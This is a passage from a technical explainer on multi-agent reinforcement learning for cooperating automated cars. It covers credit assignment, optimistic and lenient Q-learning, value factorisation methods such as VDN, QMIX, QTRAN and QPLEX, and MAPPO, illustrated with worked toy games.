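| Tries of each action until the difference is twice its standard error | 32 | 288 |
| Share of the time the worse action has the higher Q-value | 6% | 30% |

The last row assumes a learning rate of 0.1, bell-shaped noise and equally frequent updates of both actions. Under these assumptions, a car in the team of ten would prefer the wrong action almost a third of the time, even if its partners never changed their policies. Averaging the reward over the cars instead of summing it does not change this rate, because it shrinks car 1's effect and the noise by the same factor.

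The number of tries in this model grows in proportion to $N-1$. Similarly, Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms that learn only from a global reward need, in the worst case, a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. They also showed that, with local rewards, a class of algorithms can learn from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. On the road, local rewards have drawbacks of their own, as the merging experiments show.

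A shared reward can also produce a "lazy agent", one that learns to do nothing because its teammates already earn the reward. Suppose car 1 has learned to open gaps and earns the team 8. Car 2 could add 2, but while it is still learning it succeeds one time in five and otherwise lowers the team's reward by 5. Trying gives the team 4.4 on average and idling gives 8, so car 2 learns to idle. The team's total may still look respectable. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, found that policies with nearly identical returns can differ substantially in how the agents coordinate. They therefore also measure, for example, how often agents pick the same task, how often this forces one of them to idle, and how widely the agents spread over the tasks.

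Difference rewards attack the credit problem at its source. Each car learns from the team reward minus the reward the team would have received if that car had taken some default action $c_i$, such as holding its speed:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (c_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}))$$

In the model above, the other cars' contributions appear in both terms of $D_1$ and cancel, so car 1 learns as quickly with ten cars as with two. The subtracted term does not depend on car 1's actual action, so any change in that action that raises $D_1$ raises the team reward by the same amount. This method requires calculating the reward a second time for every car at every step. A simulator can do that easily for the immediate reward, but working out how the next ten seconds would have gone without car 1's manoeuvre requires simulating the traffic again.

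In *Multiagent Learning for Black Box System Reward Functions*, Tumer and Agogino tested their method on a marketing problem and on air traffic flow. They report a 44% improvement over a plain team reward and, for difference rewards, a speed-up proportional to the number of agents.

Difference rewards do not solve the lane-swap problem, however. With Hold as the default action, each car gets 8 − (−12) = 20 if both start, −12 if it starts alone, and 0 if it chooses another action. Against a random partner, Start averages −1.33, which is as far below the alternatives as before. Subtracting a term that depends only on the partner's action can remove noise, but it can't change which action has the higher average reward.

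### Repairs that keep learning independent

In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) group the obstacles to coordination into five types. Two are the traps above under other names. "Pareto-selection" is miscoordination, and a "shadowed equilibrium" is roughly the lane swap's problem, a good joint action that is heavily penalised if one agent deviates alone. Two more, non-stationarity and the noise that one agent's exploration adds to everyone's reward, come from the partners' learning. The fifth is randomness in the environment. An independent learner cannot tell from a low reward whether its partner changed its policy, its partner was exploring, or something went wrong by chance.

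Plain Q-learning has no mechanism for any of the five, but a careful exploration schedule can make up for this. In the penalty game with $k = -100$, Matignon and colleagues multiplied the temperature by a constant factor each round. The learners found a best joint action in 62% of trials with a factor of 0.99, 97% with 0.997, and 73% with 0.998. In the climbing game, the best schedule the researchers found succeeded in only 16% of trials.

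The boldest repair is optimism. Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning (2000) assumes that the partners will eventually play their part, so it never lowers a value:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left(Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Each car's values begin at the lowest possible reward. In the lane swap, two cars choosing at random start together in one decision out of nine on average. The first time they do, each records a value of 8 for Start and keeps it, while the values of the other actions never rise above 0.

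Optimism alone does not prevent miscoordination. In the penalty game, $a$ and $c$ can both earn 10, so two optimistic agents that choose between them at random match half the time. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat measured 50.6% in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*. Lauer and Riedmiller's full method therefore adds a rule that an agent changes its preferred action only when that action no longer has the highest value. The agents then keep the first good joint action they find. This method provably finds the best joint policy whenever rewards and transitions are deterministic.

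Hysteretic Q-learning is a softer version that learns quickly from good news and slowly from bad:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a_i), \qquad Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, disappointments count a tenth as much as pleasant surprises. Against a random partner in the lane swap, the value of Start settles around 4.7 and that of the alternatives around −0.6, so both cars learn to start. Over 3,000 trials of the climbing game, hysteretic learners found the best joint action 99.5% of the time and plain Q-learners 12.1%.

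Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, start from the fact that an agent's picture of the joint actions depends on what its teammates currently choose, and early in training they choose badly. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has a temperature $T$ that falls by half a per cent each time the agent takes it. The agent always learns from a result at least as good as its current estimate. It learns from a worse one only with probability

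$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)}$$

where $\theta$ sets how long the lenience lasts. With $\theta = 1$ and the starting temperature of 50, the agent accepts 2% of bad results. After about 640 tries of the same action the temperature is down to 2, and it accepts 39%. In the lane swap, the partner should have learned to start by then, so a fair average no longer counts against starting.

### Why optimism misleads in traffic

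All three updates discount bad results on the assumption that the partner probably caused them, but in traffic a human driver may have caused them instead. Suppose a car cuts into a gap between two human-driven cars. Whatever the automated partner does, the reward is 10 three times in ten, when the driver behind happens to brake, and −12 otherwise, for an average of −5.4. An optimistic learner values cutting in at 10 and prefers it to the lane swap. A hysteretic learner with the rates above settles on a value of about 5.8, still higher than its value for Start against a random partner.

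Researchers test this with versions of the climbing game that have random rewards. In the partly random version, when both agents choose $b$ they get a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner values $b$ at 14, above the 11 for $a$. In the fully random version, every joint action has two possible rewards. Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game, then ran it 10,000 times. The last column of the table covers one of their own games, in which random transitions between states cause relative overgeneralisation.

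| Share of runs that ended in the best policy | Climbing, fixed rewards | Climbing, partly random | Climbing, fully random | Random transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% | 53% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% | 23% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% | 27% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% | 73% |

The last column is the most worrying for driving. When the game's next state was random, plain Q-learning beat both the optimistic and the hysteretic learners by a wide margin. Lenient learning did best, probably because it takes into account that bad outcomes caused by unskilled partners become rarer during training, while those caused by randomness in the environment do not. The lenient method is Wei and Luke's own, but Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) also describe leniency as more robust than hysteretic learning when several of these problems occur together.

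Lenience also has drawbacks. In one of Wei and Luke's runs of the penalty game with extreme lenience, the estimated values of both good actions stayed near 10 for about 6,500 rounds before one agent settled on $a$ and the other followed. This form of the method also works only with tables, because it needs a temperature for every action in every state. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* adapts it to DQNs by mapping situations and actions to temperatures that control how readily the network learns from bad results in the replay buffer. In object-carrying tasks that included random rewards, the lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to converge to the best policy.

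*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes MaxMax Q-learning, a newer method that is optimistic about next states rather than rewards. Each agent samples possible next states and learns from the one with the highest Q-value, as if its partners had cooperated to bring it about. On a road, the best next state may instead depend on a human driver who happened to brake, and the car would need some way to tell this apart from cooperation.

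Optimistic learning can also lead to more collisions, even when it improves the main score. Matignon and colleagues' survey includes a pursuit task on a 10×10 grid, where two predators lost 50 points if they ended up in the same cell or if one attacked the prey without support. The prey moved at random, and the predators' moves sometimes did not go as intended. Over the last 1,000 test trials, the optimistic learners incurred 6,109 penalties, the hysteretic ones 3,333 and the plain Q-learners 2,325, though the plain learners also caught the fewest prey. If the penalties were crashes, few designers would accept the increase in exchange for faster traffic.

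## How do VDN and QMIX train vehicles on one shared value?

Optimistic and lenient learners have to infer whether a bad result came from the partner. A simulator records every car's action, so a central trainer can instead learn one team value $Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})$ for joint actions. For six cars with five manoeuvres each, that function has 15,625 values in every state. A car on the road also can't use it, because the other cars' next actions are unknown. VDN and QMIX avoid both problems by computing the team value from one Q-value per car.

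### The condition that lets cars act alone

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call the requirement individual-global-max, or IGM:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

The left side is the best joint action according to the team value. The right side is the set of actions the cars pick when each uses only its own Q-values and history. If the two differ, the trainer may have found a good joint manoeuvre that the cars will never carry out. The condition also reduces the computation needed for training. Q-learning needs the highest team value in the next state, and under IGM the trainer finds it by comparing 6 × 5 = 30 individual values instead of 15,625 joint ones.

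In the right-of-way game, two joint actions tie for best at 8, and no pair of individual preferences can represent both. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require only that the cars' combined choice be one of the best joint actions. For example, car 1 could prefer Go and car 2 could prefer Yield.

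If every car observes the full state, suitable Q-values always exist, because each car's Q-function can assign 1 to its part in one best joint action and 0 to every other action. They may not exist if each car sees only part of the state. Suppose car 1 should go unless a cyclist is crossing, and only car 2 can see the cyclist. Car 1's history is the same whether or not the cyclist is there, so no $Q_1$ can pick the right action in both cases.

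### VDN adds the values up

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) use the simplest construction that satisfies IGM:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each term is largest when its car picks its own best action, so the sum is largest when every car does. The trainer runs ordinary deep Q-learning on the sum, minimizing $(y - Q_{tot})^2$, where $y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')$ and $r$ is the team reward. The individual Q-values have no targets of their own, and only their sum estimates a return.

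Suppose car 1 values Go at 2 and car 2 values Yield at 1, so the team estimate is their sum, 3. They take those actions and the team earns 8. The gap is 5, and at a learning rate of 0.1 both values rise by 0.5. With independent learning, car 1 would have moved its value towards 8, as if it had earned the whole reward.

The difference matters more in larger teams. In the ten-car model of credit assignment, one car's choice was worth 1, while the other nine cars added noise with a standard deviation of 6. VDN subtracts the other cars' Q-values before adjusting car 1's. If each car's contribution depends only on its own actions and observations, this removes the noise once those Q-values are accurate. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which introduced VDN, reports that independent learners and a fully centralised learner both did poorly on a single joint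 reward, and that summing per-agent Q-values did much better.

But summing the agents' values restricts what VDN can represent. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between a sure reward of 7 and a second game, which pays 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. After training with fully random exploration, independent Q-learning valued entering the second game at about 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. VDN's best estimate for the second game was 6.5. Both methods therefore took the 7, while QMIX learned the value 8 and chose the second game.

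### QMIX, step by step

QMIX replaces the sum with a function that the trainer learns, on the condition that raising any one car's Q-value never lowers the team value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every car } i$$

Training runs as follows:

1. Each car feeds its current observation and its previous action into a recurrent agent network, which outputs one Q-value per manoeuvre. The cars often share one such network.
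2. Each car picks a manoeuvre by ε-greedy exploration, and the simulator stores the state, the joint action and the team reward.
3. The trainer draws a batch of past episodes and feeds the Q-values of the actions taken into a mixing network, which outputs $Q_{tot}$.
4. Hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network, read the global state and produce the mixing weights. Taking absolute values keeps the weights non-negative.
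5. The trainer compares $Q_{tot}$ with the target $y$ and adjusts the agent networks and hypernetworks together to shrink the one squared gap.
6. After training, the designer discards the mixing network and hypernetworks. Each car keeps only its agent network.

Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, write the mixing network as

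$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\, \phi(W_1 \mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1) + b_2, \qquad W_1 = |h_{1}(s)|, \quad \mathbf{w}_2 = |h_{2}(s)|$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ lists the cars' Q-values, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hypernetworks, and $\phi$ is a curve that always rises. The biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $b_2$ also depend on the state but may be negative.

QMIX feeds the state to the hypernetworks because, if the state went into the mixing network alongside the Q-values, the non-negative weights would force the team value to rise with every state variable. A larger gap or a higher speed could then never lower the team value. In the two-step game, removing the mixing network's nonlinearity, which left only a weighted sum, brought the learned value of the second game back down to about 6.6.

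The gradient shows how QMIX divides the credit:

$$\Delta\theta_i \;\propto\; (y - Q_{tot})\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\,\nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i$$

QMIX multiplies the same error by each car's own sensitivity, $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$. Suppose that in some state the sensitivities are 0.9 for a ramp car, 0.8 for the car opening a gap and 0.05 for a car far ahead. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 5 then changes their values by 0.45, 0.4 and 0.025, while VDN would change all three by 0.5. But no sensitivity can be negative, so after a crash the values of every car's chosen action fall together. QMIX can only reduce the drop for a car that didn't contribute to the crash by making its sensitivity close to zero.

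Applying this to traffic requires design choices that aren't part of the algorithm. In *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022) train eight automated cars at a crossing without signals. Each car observes only its own position and speed, picks one of a few fixed accelerations, and shares a team reward for speed and for avoiding collisions. The global state is the eight observations joined into one, so the human-driven cars appear in neither the mixing network's input nor the automated cars' inputs, even though they affect the reward.

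### Why monotonic mixing is enough

Let $a_i^*$ be the action with the highest $Q_i$ for each car, and take any other joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Replace $a_1$ with $a_1^*$. This cannot lower $Q_1$, so by the monotonic rule it cannot lower $Q_{tot}$. Do the same for car 2, then car 3, and so on. After $n$ replacements the joint action is $(a_1^*,\dots,a_n^*)$ and the team value has never fallen, so

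$$Q_{tot}(a_1^*,\dots,a_n^*) \ge Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{a}$$

The proof says nothing about whether $Q_{tot}$ is accurate. It guarantees only that the cars will carry out whatever the trainer's estimate ranks highest.

### What a shared target repairs

Independent learning is unstable because car 1's reward for Go depends on a partner whose behaviour changes. VDN and QMIX record both cars' actions, and the reward for a given joint action in a given state stays the same throughout training, so an old record of both cars going and crashing is still correct. The target for future rewards doesn't depend on old partners either, since it uses the team's current best joint action.

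Old data can still cause harm because of the restriction on $Q_{tot}$. The buffer that trapped the independent learners in the right-of-way game came half from a period when both cars preferred Yield and half from one when both preferred Go. Every entry is now correctly labelled, but a sum cannot fit all four outcomes, so it fits the frequent ones. The best-fitting sum over that buffer assigns −3.8 to the outcome where one car goes and the other yields, whose true value is 8, and 1.2 to the outcome where both yield. Both cars therefore keep yielding, as the independent learners did.

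Exploration doesn't improve either. Each car still makes its random choices separately, so two cars that have settled on holding their lanes try the lane swap together about once in 900 decisions. Partial views also remain a problem. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the QMIX paper, points out that if a car's limited view leads it to rank two actions in the wrong order, the mixing network cannot correct the order, even though it receives the full state.

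### Fitting "who goes first"

In the right-of-way game, Go is better for car 1 if car 2 yields, and Yield is better if car 2 goes. A monotonic function must rank car 1's actions the same way whatever car 2 does, so it cannot represent the game exactly. This restriction applies only to actions taken at the same moment. If car 1 can already see car 2 braking, that observation is in its history, and its ranking can depend on it. With a decision every 0.2 seconds, much of the negotiation at a junction consists of reacting to what the other car has already done, so the restriction matters most where both cars must commit at once.

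The fit depends on the data. The table gives the best fits, by squared error, to data where both cars choose at random and to data where car 1 has settled on going and car 2 on yielding, with 10% exploration.

| Joint action | True reward | VDN, random data | Monotonic, random data | VDN, settled data | Monotonic, settled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | −10 | −3.5 | −10 | −8.8 | −9.1 |
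| Car 1 goes, car 2 yields | 8 | 1.5 | 5.33 | 7.9 | 8 |
| Car 1 yields, car 2 goes | 8 | 1.5 | 5.33 | −15.5 | −9.1 |
| Both yield | 0 | 6.5 | 5.33 | 1.2 | 0 |

On random data, VDN rates gridlock highest. The monotonic fit rates the crash lowest and gives the other three outcomes their average value. But to rate the crash lowest, it has to rank Yield above Go for both cars, so both yield and the team earns nothing.

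When trained on data from cars that have already settled on a convention, both VDN and QMIX rank that convention first, and QMIX's monotonic fit gives its exact value. Both methods badly misjudge the value of the opposite convention, but these cars almost never use it. QMIX keeps ranking the settled convention first as long as each car explores less than about a third of the time.

VDN and QMIX can therefore represent a convention only once the data favour one, and neither has a mechanism for making that happen. If both cars have been yielding with 10% exploration, the best fit to the newest data ranks Go as the best action for both cars, whether the method is VDN or QMIX's monotonic mixing. If the cars refitted completely after every policy change, they would cycle between gridlock and crashes, as independent learners do, unless chance differences between them broke the cycle.

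VDN's resemblance to independent learning is exact in one-step games where the cars choose independently of each other. The best sum is then

$$Q_{tot}(a_1,a_2) = E[r\,|\,a_1] + E[r\,|\,a_2] - E[r]$$

The first two terms are the averages that independent learners estimate, so VDN and independent learning rank each car's actions in the same order. VDN's estimates are less noisy, and it predicts the team's future reward more accurately, which matters when earlier decisions depend on that prediction.

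### Fitting the lane swap

For the lane-swap game, the settled data come from cars that start only when exploring, which is once in 30 decisions.

| Joint action | True reward | VDN, random data | Monotonic, random data | VDN, settled data | Monotonic, settled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 8 | −6.22 | 8 | −21.9 | −11.7 |
| Only one starts | −12 | −4.89 | −6 | −11.0 | −11.7 |
| Neither starts | 0 | −3.56 | −6 | 0.0 | 0 |

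VDN ranks the best joint action last on either kind of data. The monotonic column for random data disagrees with a well-known result in *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020), which uses these payoffs as an example where QMIX's best fit picks the wrong action. The fit given there assigns −12 to both cars starting and has a total squared error of 400 over the nine joint actions. Another monotonic fit, which assigns 8 to both cars starting and −6 to every other joint action, has an error of 288 and ranks the best joint action first. The monotonic rule alone therefore doesn't prevent cars from learning the swap.

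Still, the right ranking fits only slightly better when the cars choose at random. A fit that ranks Start last and gives it −8 whatever the partner does has an error of 320, and it becomes the better fit once each car starts less than about 31.5% of the time, just below the one-third that random choice gives. Start does worse on average against a random partner, so the cars will usually start less often. Once they start only when exploring, the wrong ranking has about one-twentieth the error of the right one.

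In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX with ordinary near-greedy exploration on the same payoffs, but with 12 in place of 8. Consistent with this account, QMIX's estimate for the best joint action ended up at −12.

### Three ways round the restriction

QTRAN also sums individual values, but the sum need not match the joint value for every joint action. A separate network learns the joint value $Q_{jt}$ without any restriction. The sum, plus a correction for partial views, must equal $Q_{jt}$ at the cars' preferred joint action and be at least $Q_{jt}$ for every other joint action. In the lane swap, each car could value Start at 4 and the other actions at 0. The sum is then 8 when both start, which is correct, and 0 when neither does. It is 4 when only one starts, which is far too high but harmless because both cars still choose Start.

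Enforcing these conditions exactly would require checking every joint action. QTRAN instead penalises violations on the sampled data in its training loss, so IGM holds only approximately. Rashid and colleagues found the penalties difficult to optimise in complex tasks.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing but weights the fitting errors. Errors on joint actions that look at least as good as the current choice get a weight of 1, and the rest get a smaller weight α. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with an ideal fit over all joint actions, a small enough α gives the best joint action the highest fitted value. The method needs a second, unrestricted value network to estimate which actions look good, and on one hard StarCraft map the design of that network made Weighted QMIX perform worse than plain QMIX.

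The weights also have to make up for scarce data, because the trainer still samples from the replay buffer. For the lane-swapping cars, which start a swap once in 30 decisions, α would have to be below about 0.03, even if the second network already correctly valued the swap at 8.

QPLEX changes the mixing function itself. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, split each Q-value into the value of the situation, $V_i$, and the advantage of the action, $A_i$, which is zero for the car's best action and otherwise at most zero. The team value is then

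$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, A_i, \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action. In the lane swap, suppose the $V_i$ add up to 8, Start has an advantage of 0, and every other action has an advantage of −1. If only one car starts, a weight of 20 on the other car gives 8 − 20 = −12. If neither starts, a weight of 4 on each gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, so the fit is exact. QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM, but it needs an attention network to compute the weights.

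A method that can represent the right answer may still fail to find it in training. Rashid and colleagues tested QPLEX on a pursuit task in which eight agents lost 2 points whenever one of them tried to catch prey alone. QPLEX failed to solve it, while Weighted QMIX succeeded.

### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Tao and colleagues explain such failures through stable points. A joint action is stable if the cars still prefer it after the values are refitted. They find that QPLEX can have several bad stable points. In the lane swap, for example, while both cars prefer Hold, QPLEX cannot rate any joint action above both holding, so it estimates the value of both starting as about 0 instead of 8. This error is large, but it hardly affects the loss because it occurs on only one decision in 900. Tao and colleagues also give a payoff table in which the best joint action isn't stable under Weighted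 QMIX for any α, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier theorem.

The paper's own method repeats the fit in rounds. After the first round selects a joint action, the second round fits only the improvement over it and counts anything worse as zero. If the first round selects Hold for both lane-swap cars, the second-round targets are 8 for both starting and 0 for everything else, which a monotonic function fits exactly. In the pursuit task with eight agents, every method did well when lone attempts carried no penalty. With a 5-point penalty, the older methods learned not to attack at all, and the multi-round method did best.

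In this method, each agent's network takes the previous round's choices as input, and another network uses every agent's history to determine when the rounds end. Cars would have to exchange this information several times within each decision, so the method gives up part of the decentralized execution that IGM was meant to provide.

Hu and colleagues instead removed the monotonic rule. With random exploration, an unrestricted mixing network can fit the rewards perfectly and still leave the cars with the wrong individual preferences. They proved that with nearly greedy exploration these wrong solutions are unstable, so training moves away from them. On the payoffs where QMIX learned −12, the unrestricted network learned the correct value of 12, and each agent preferred its part of that joint action.

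The proof covers a single decision with one best joint action, so it doesn't settle the right-of-way game. Without the rule, the agents' individual choices may also not form the best joint action until training has converged, which makes the usual maximum in the Q-learning target unreliable. Hu and colleagues therefore used the next joint action the agents actually took instead. They also rewarded visits to unfamiliar states, having found that more exploration helped the unrestricted version but not QMIX.

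### Values that creep upwards

Any Q-learner that takes the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overestimate. If five actions are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.16. VDN adds up one such maximum per car, so with six cars the total overestimate averages about 7. QMIX's monotonic mixing passes the errors on in the same direction, because a higher $Q_i$ can never lower $Q_{tot}$.

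Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021) found in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that QMIX overestimates values more severely than researchers had realised, and that existing remedies did not help. They penalise joint values that rise far above a baseline, and replace the maximum with an average weighted towards high values.

*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) describes how overestimation builds up. Overestimated individual values raise the team target, and training on that target raises the individual values further, which raises the next target. With a discount factor of 0.99, very little of the error fades from one step to the next. In QMIX, the sensitivities $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$ also keep growing as the overestimation grows, which amplifies it further. To reduce the overestimation, the paper combines ensembles of value networks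 with a penalty on the hypernetworks that produce the mixing weights.

Mu and colleagues ran into a possibly related problem in their platooning work. Without layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, the team value was prone to collapse late in training after a long stable period. Normalising each car's features removed the collapse. An independent DQN also overestimates, but its target includes only its own value.

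### Cars that come and go

The number of automated cars near a junction keeps changing, whereas a StarCraft battle starts with a known number of soldiers. In the mixing formula, $W_1$ has one column per car, so a mixing network built for six cars cannot take a seventh. The agent networks have a similar problem if their input lists the other cars one by one.

Guo and colleagues keep the number of controlled cars at eight. When one leaves the crossing, the algorithm takes over the car behind it. This works in a simulator where any car can become automated, but not on a road where most cars have human drivers.

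Mu and colleagues replace the list with a grid centred on each car. Each occupied cell holds the relative position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle there, whether it is automated, and whether it is changing lanes. A convolutional network reads the grid, which stays the same size however many cars are present. This is enough on the road, where the cars drive without the mixing network. During training, the mixer still needs one input per car, so a designer must either set a maximum number of cars and leave some slots empty, or use a mixing function that accepts any number of inputs.

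VDN's sum accepts any number of cars, but the scale of the team value then depends on the size of the team. If the team reward is an average over the cars, as in the platooning work, each car's Q-value has to shrink as more cars join, and a car that sees only its surroundings cannot tell how large the team is.

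## What does MAPPO's centralised critic change?

VDN and QMIX have to restrict the team value because each car must find its part of the best joint action from its own Q-values. MAPPO needs no such restriction because each car drives with a policy network that outputs a probability for every manoeuvre, and the team value only helps to train that network. The cars don't need the critic, which estimates the team value, after training, so during training the critic can use anything the simulator records. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes MAPPO alongside IPPO, the same algorithm with a critic that receives only the car's own observations.

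### One round of training

1. All cars drive with their current policies for a batch of episodes. The simulator stores the observations, global states, actions and team rewards, plus the probability that each policy gave to the action it took.
2. The critic $V_\phi$ estimates, from the global state, how much reward is still to come at each step.
3. The trainer computes an advantage for every decision, using a method called generalised advantage estimation:

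$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

4. The trainer adjusts the policy network to raise the clipped objective, averaged over all cars and decisions in the batch:

$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i|o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i|o_i)}$$

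5. It also trains the critic to predict the rewards that actually followed each state.
6. After a few passes over the batch, the trainer throws the data away and the cars collect a new batch.

In step 3, $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic predicted, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily later prediction errors count towards the advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error two seconds (ten decisions) after a manoeuvre counts about 54% as much as an immediate one.

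In step 4, suppose a ramp car sped up with probability 0.10 and the advantage was +2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective rises until that probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond it, so this decision provides no gradient to raise it further. If the advantage was −2, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. The clip never blocks a correction, because if other updates have lowered a good action's probability, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which still rewards raising it. Yu and colleagues also add a small bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the cars exploring.

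The critic's targets can change a lot during training. In Chen and colleagues' merging task, a collision subtracts 200 while an ordinary decision scores a few points, so typical returns shift sharply once the cars stop crashing. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from the targets and divide by their running standard deviation, then convert the critic's output back before computing advantages. This value normalisation never hurt performance in their tests, and it was critical in a navigation task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0.

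The simplest global state joins all the cars' observations into one list. For six merging cars, that list has 150 numbers, many of them describing the same vehicles, and every extra car adds 25 more. Yu and colleagues found this input ineffective, particularly with many agents. The simulator's summary of the scene worked better but left out details such as which agent the critic was evaluating. Adding each agent's observation to the summary worked best, so MAPPO's "global" state often differs from car to car.

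### Two changes at once

Replacing independent Q-learning with MAPPO changes both the critic and the way the cars update their behaviour. IPPO changes only the way they update, so it can serve as a control.

| | Independent Q-learning | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the value estimator | the car's own history | the car's own history | information from all cars |
| How the car chooses | highest Q-value, plus random exploration | probabilities from a policy network | probabilities from a policy network |
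| Training data | replay buffer with old experience | latest batch | latest batch |
| Change in behaviour per round | can reverse completely | limited by clipping | limited by clipping |

If IPPO is as steady as MAPPO on a task where independent Q-learning fluctuates, the centralised critic did not steady the training. If only MAPPO is steady, the critic probably matters. Comparing independent Q-learning only with MAPPO can't distinguish these cases, so Han and colleagues' curves are compatible with both. Even a comparison with IPPO can't separate the effects of the policy network, the fresh data and the clipping, because IPPO differs from Q-learning in all three.

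### How small steps slow the drift

When a greedy Q-learner in the right-of-way game switched its preference from Yield to Go, its partner's value for Go, which is $8 - 18p$, fell by 16.2 at once. With a clipping parameter of $\epsilon = 0.2$, MAPPO's objective goes flat before the car's probability of going has changed by more than 0.2, so the partner's value for Go changes by at most 3.6 per round. The partner then learns from a new batch that reflects the change, without old records that could outweigh it.

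The protection weakens within a round. By the fifth pass over a batch, all the cars have changed their policies, but each car's $\rho$ corrects only for its own change. MAPPO has no equivalent of Foerster and colleagues' importance weights, which corrected for the partners' changes. Yu and colleagues found that 15 passes gave worse policies than 5 or 10 on hard StarCraft maps, and that clip sizes of 0.2 or more often did worse than smaller ones. They suggested non-stationarity as the reason for both results but did not test that explanation separately.

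*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason why larger teams need smaller clips. It measures how much a policy has changed by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of actions. If every ratio stays between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, this distance is at most $\epsilon$. Each agent is affected by the sum of these distances over the whole team. For six cars, that sum is at most 1.2 with a clip of 0.2, and at most 0.3 with a clip of 0.05.

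Their theorem says that the return of agent $k$'s policy changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\,\xi\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right\}$$

where $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s update, $\alpha$ is the summed distance and $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage. Sun and colleagues present this as a guarantee of steady improvement, but the guarantee is empty at the discount factors that driving uses. The gains $U_j$ can add up to at most $2\xi\alpha$, whereas with six cars and $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is $1188\,\xi\alpha$. The right side is therefore never positive. The theorem identifies the quantity to control, but only experiments can show how tightly to control it.

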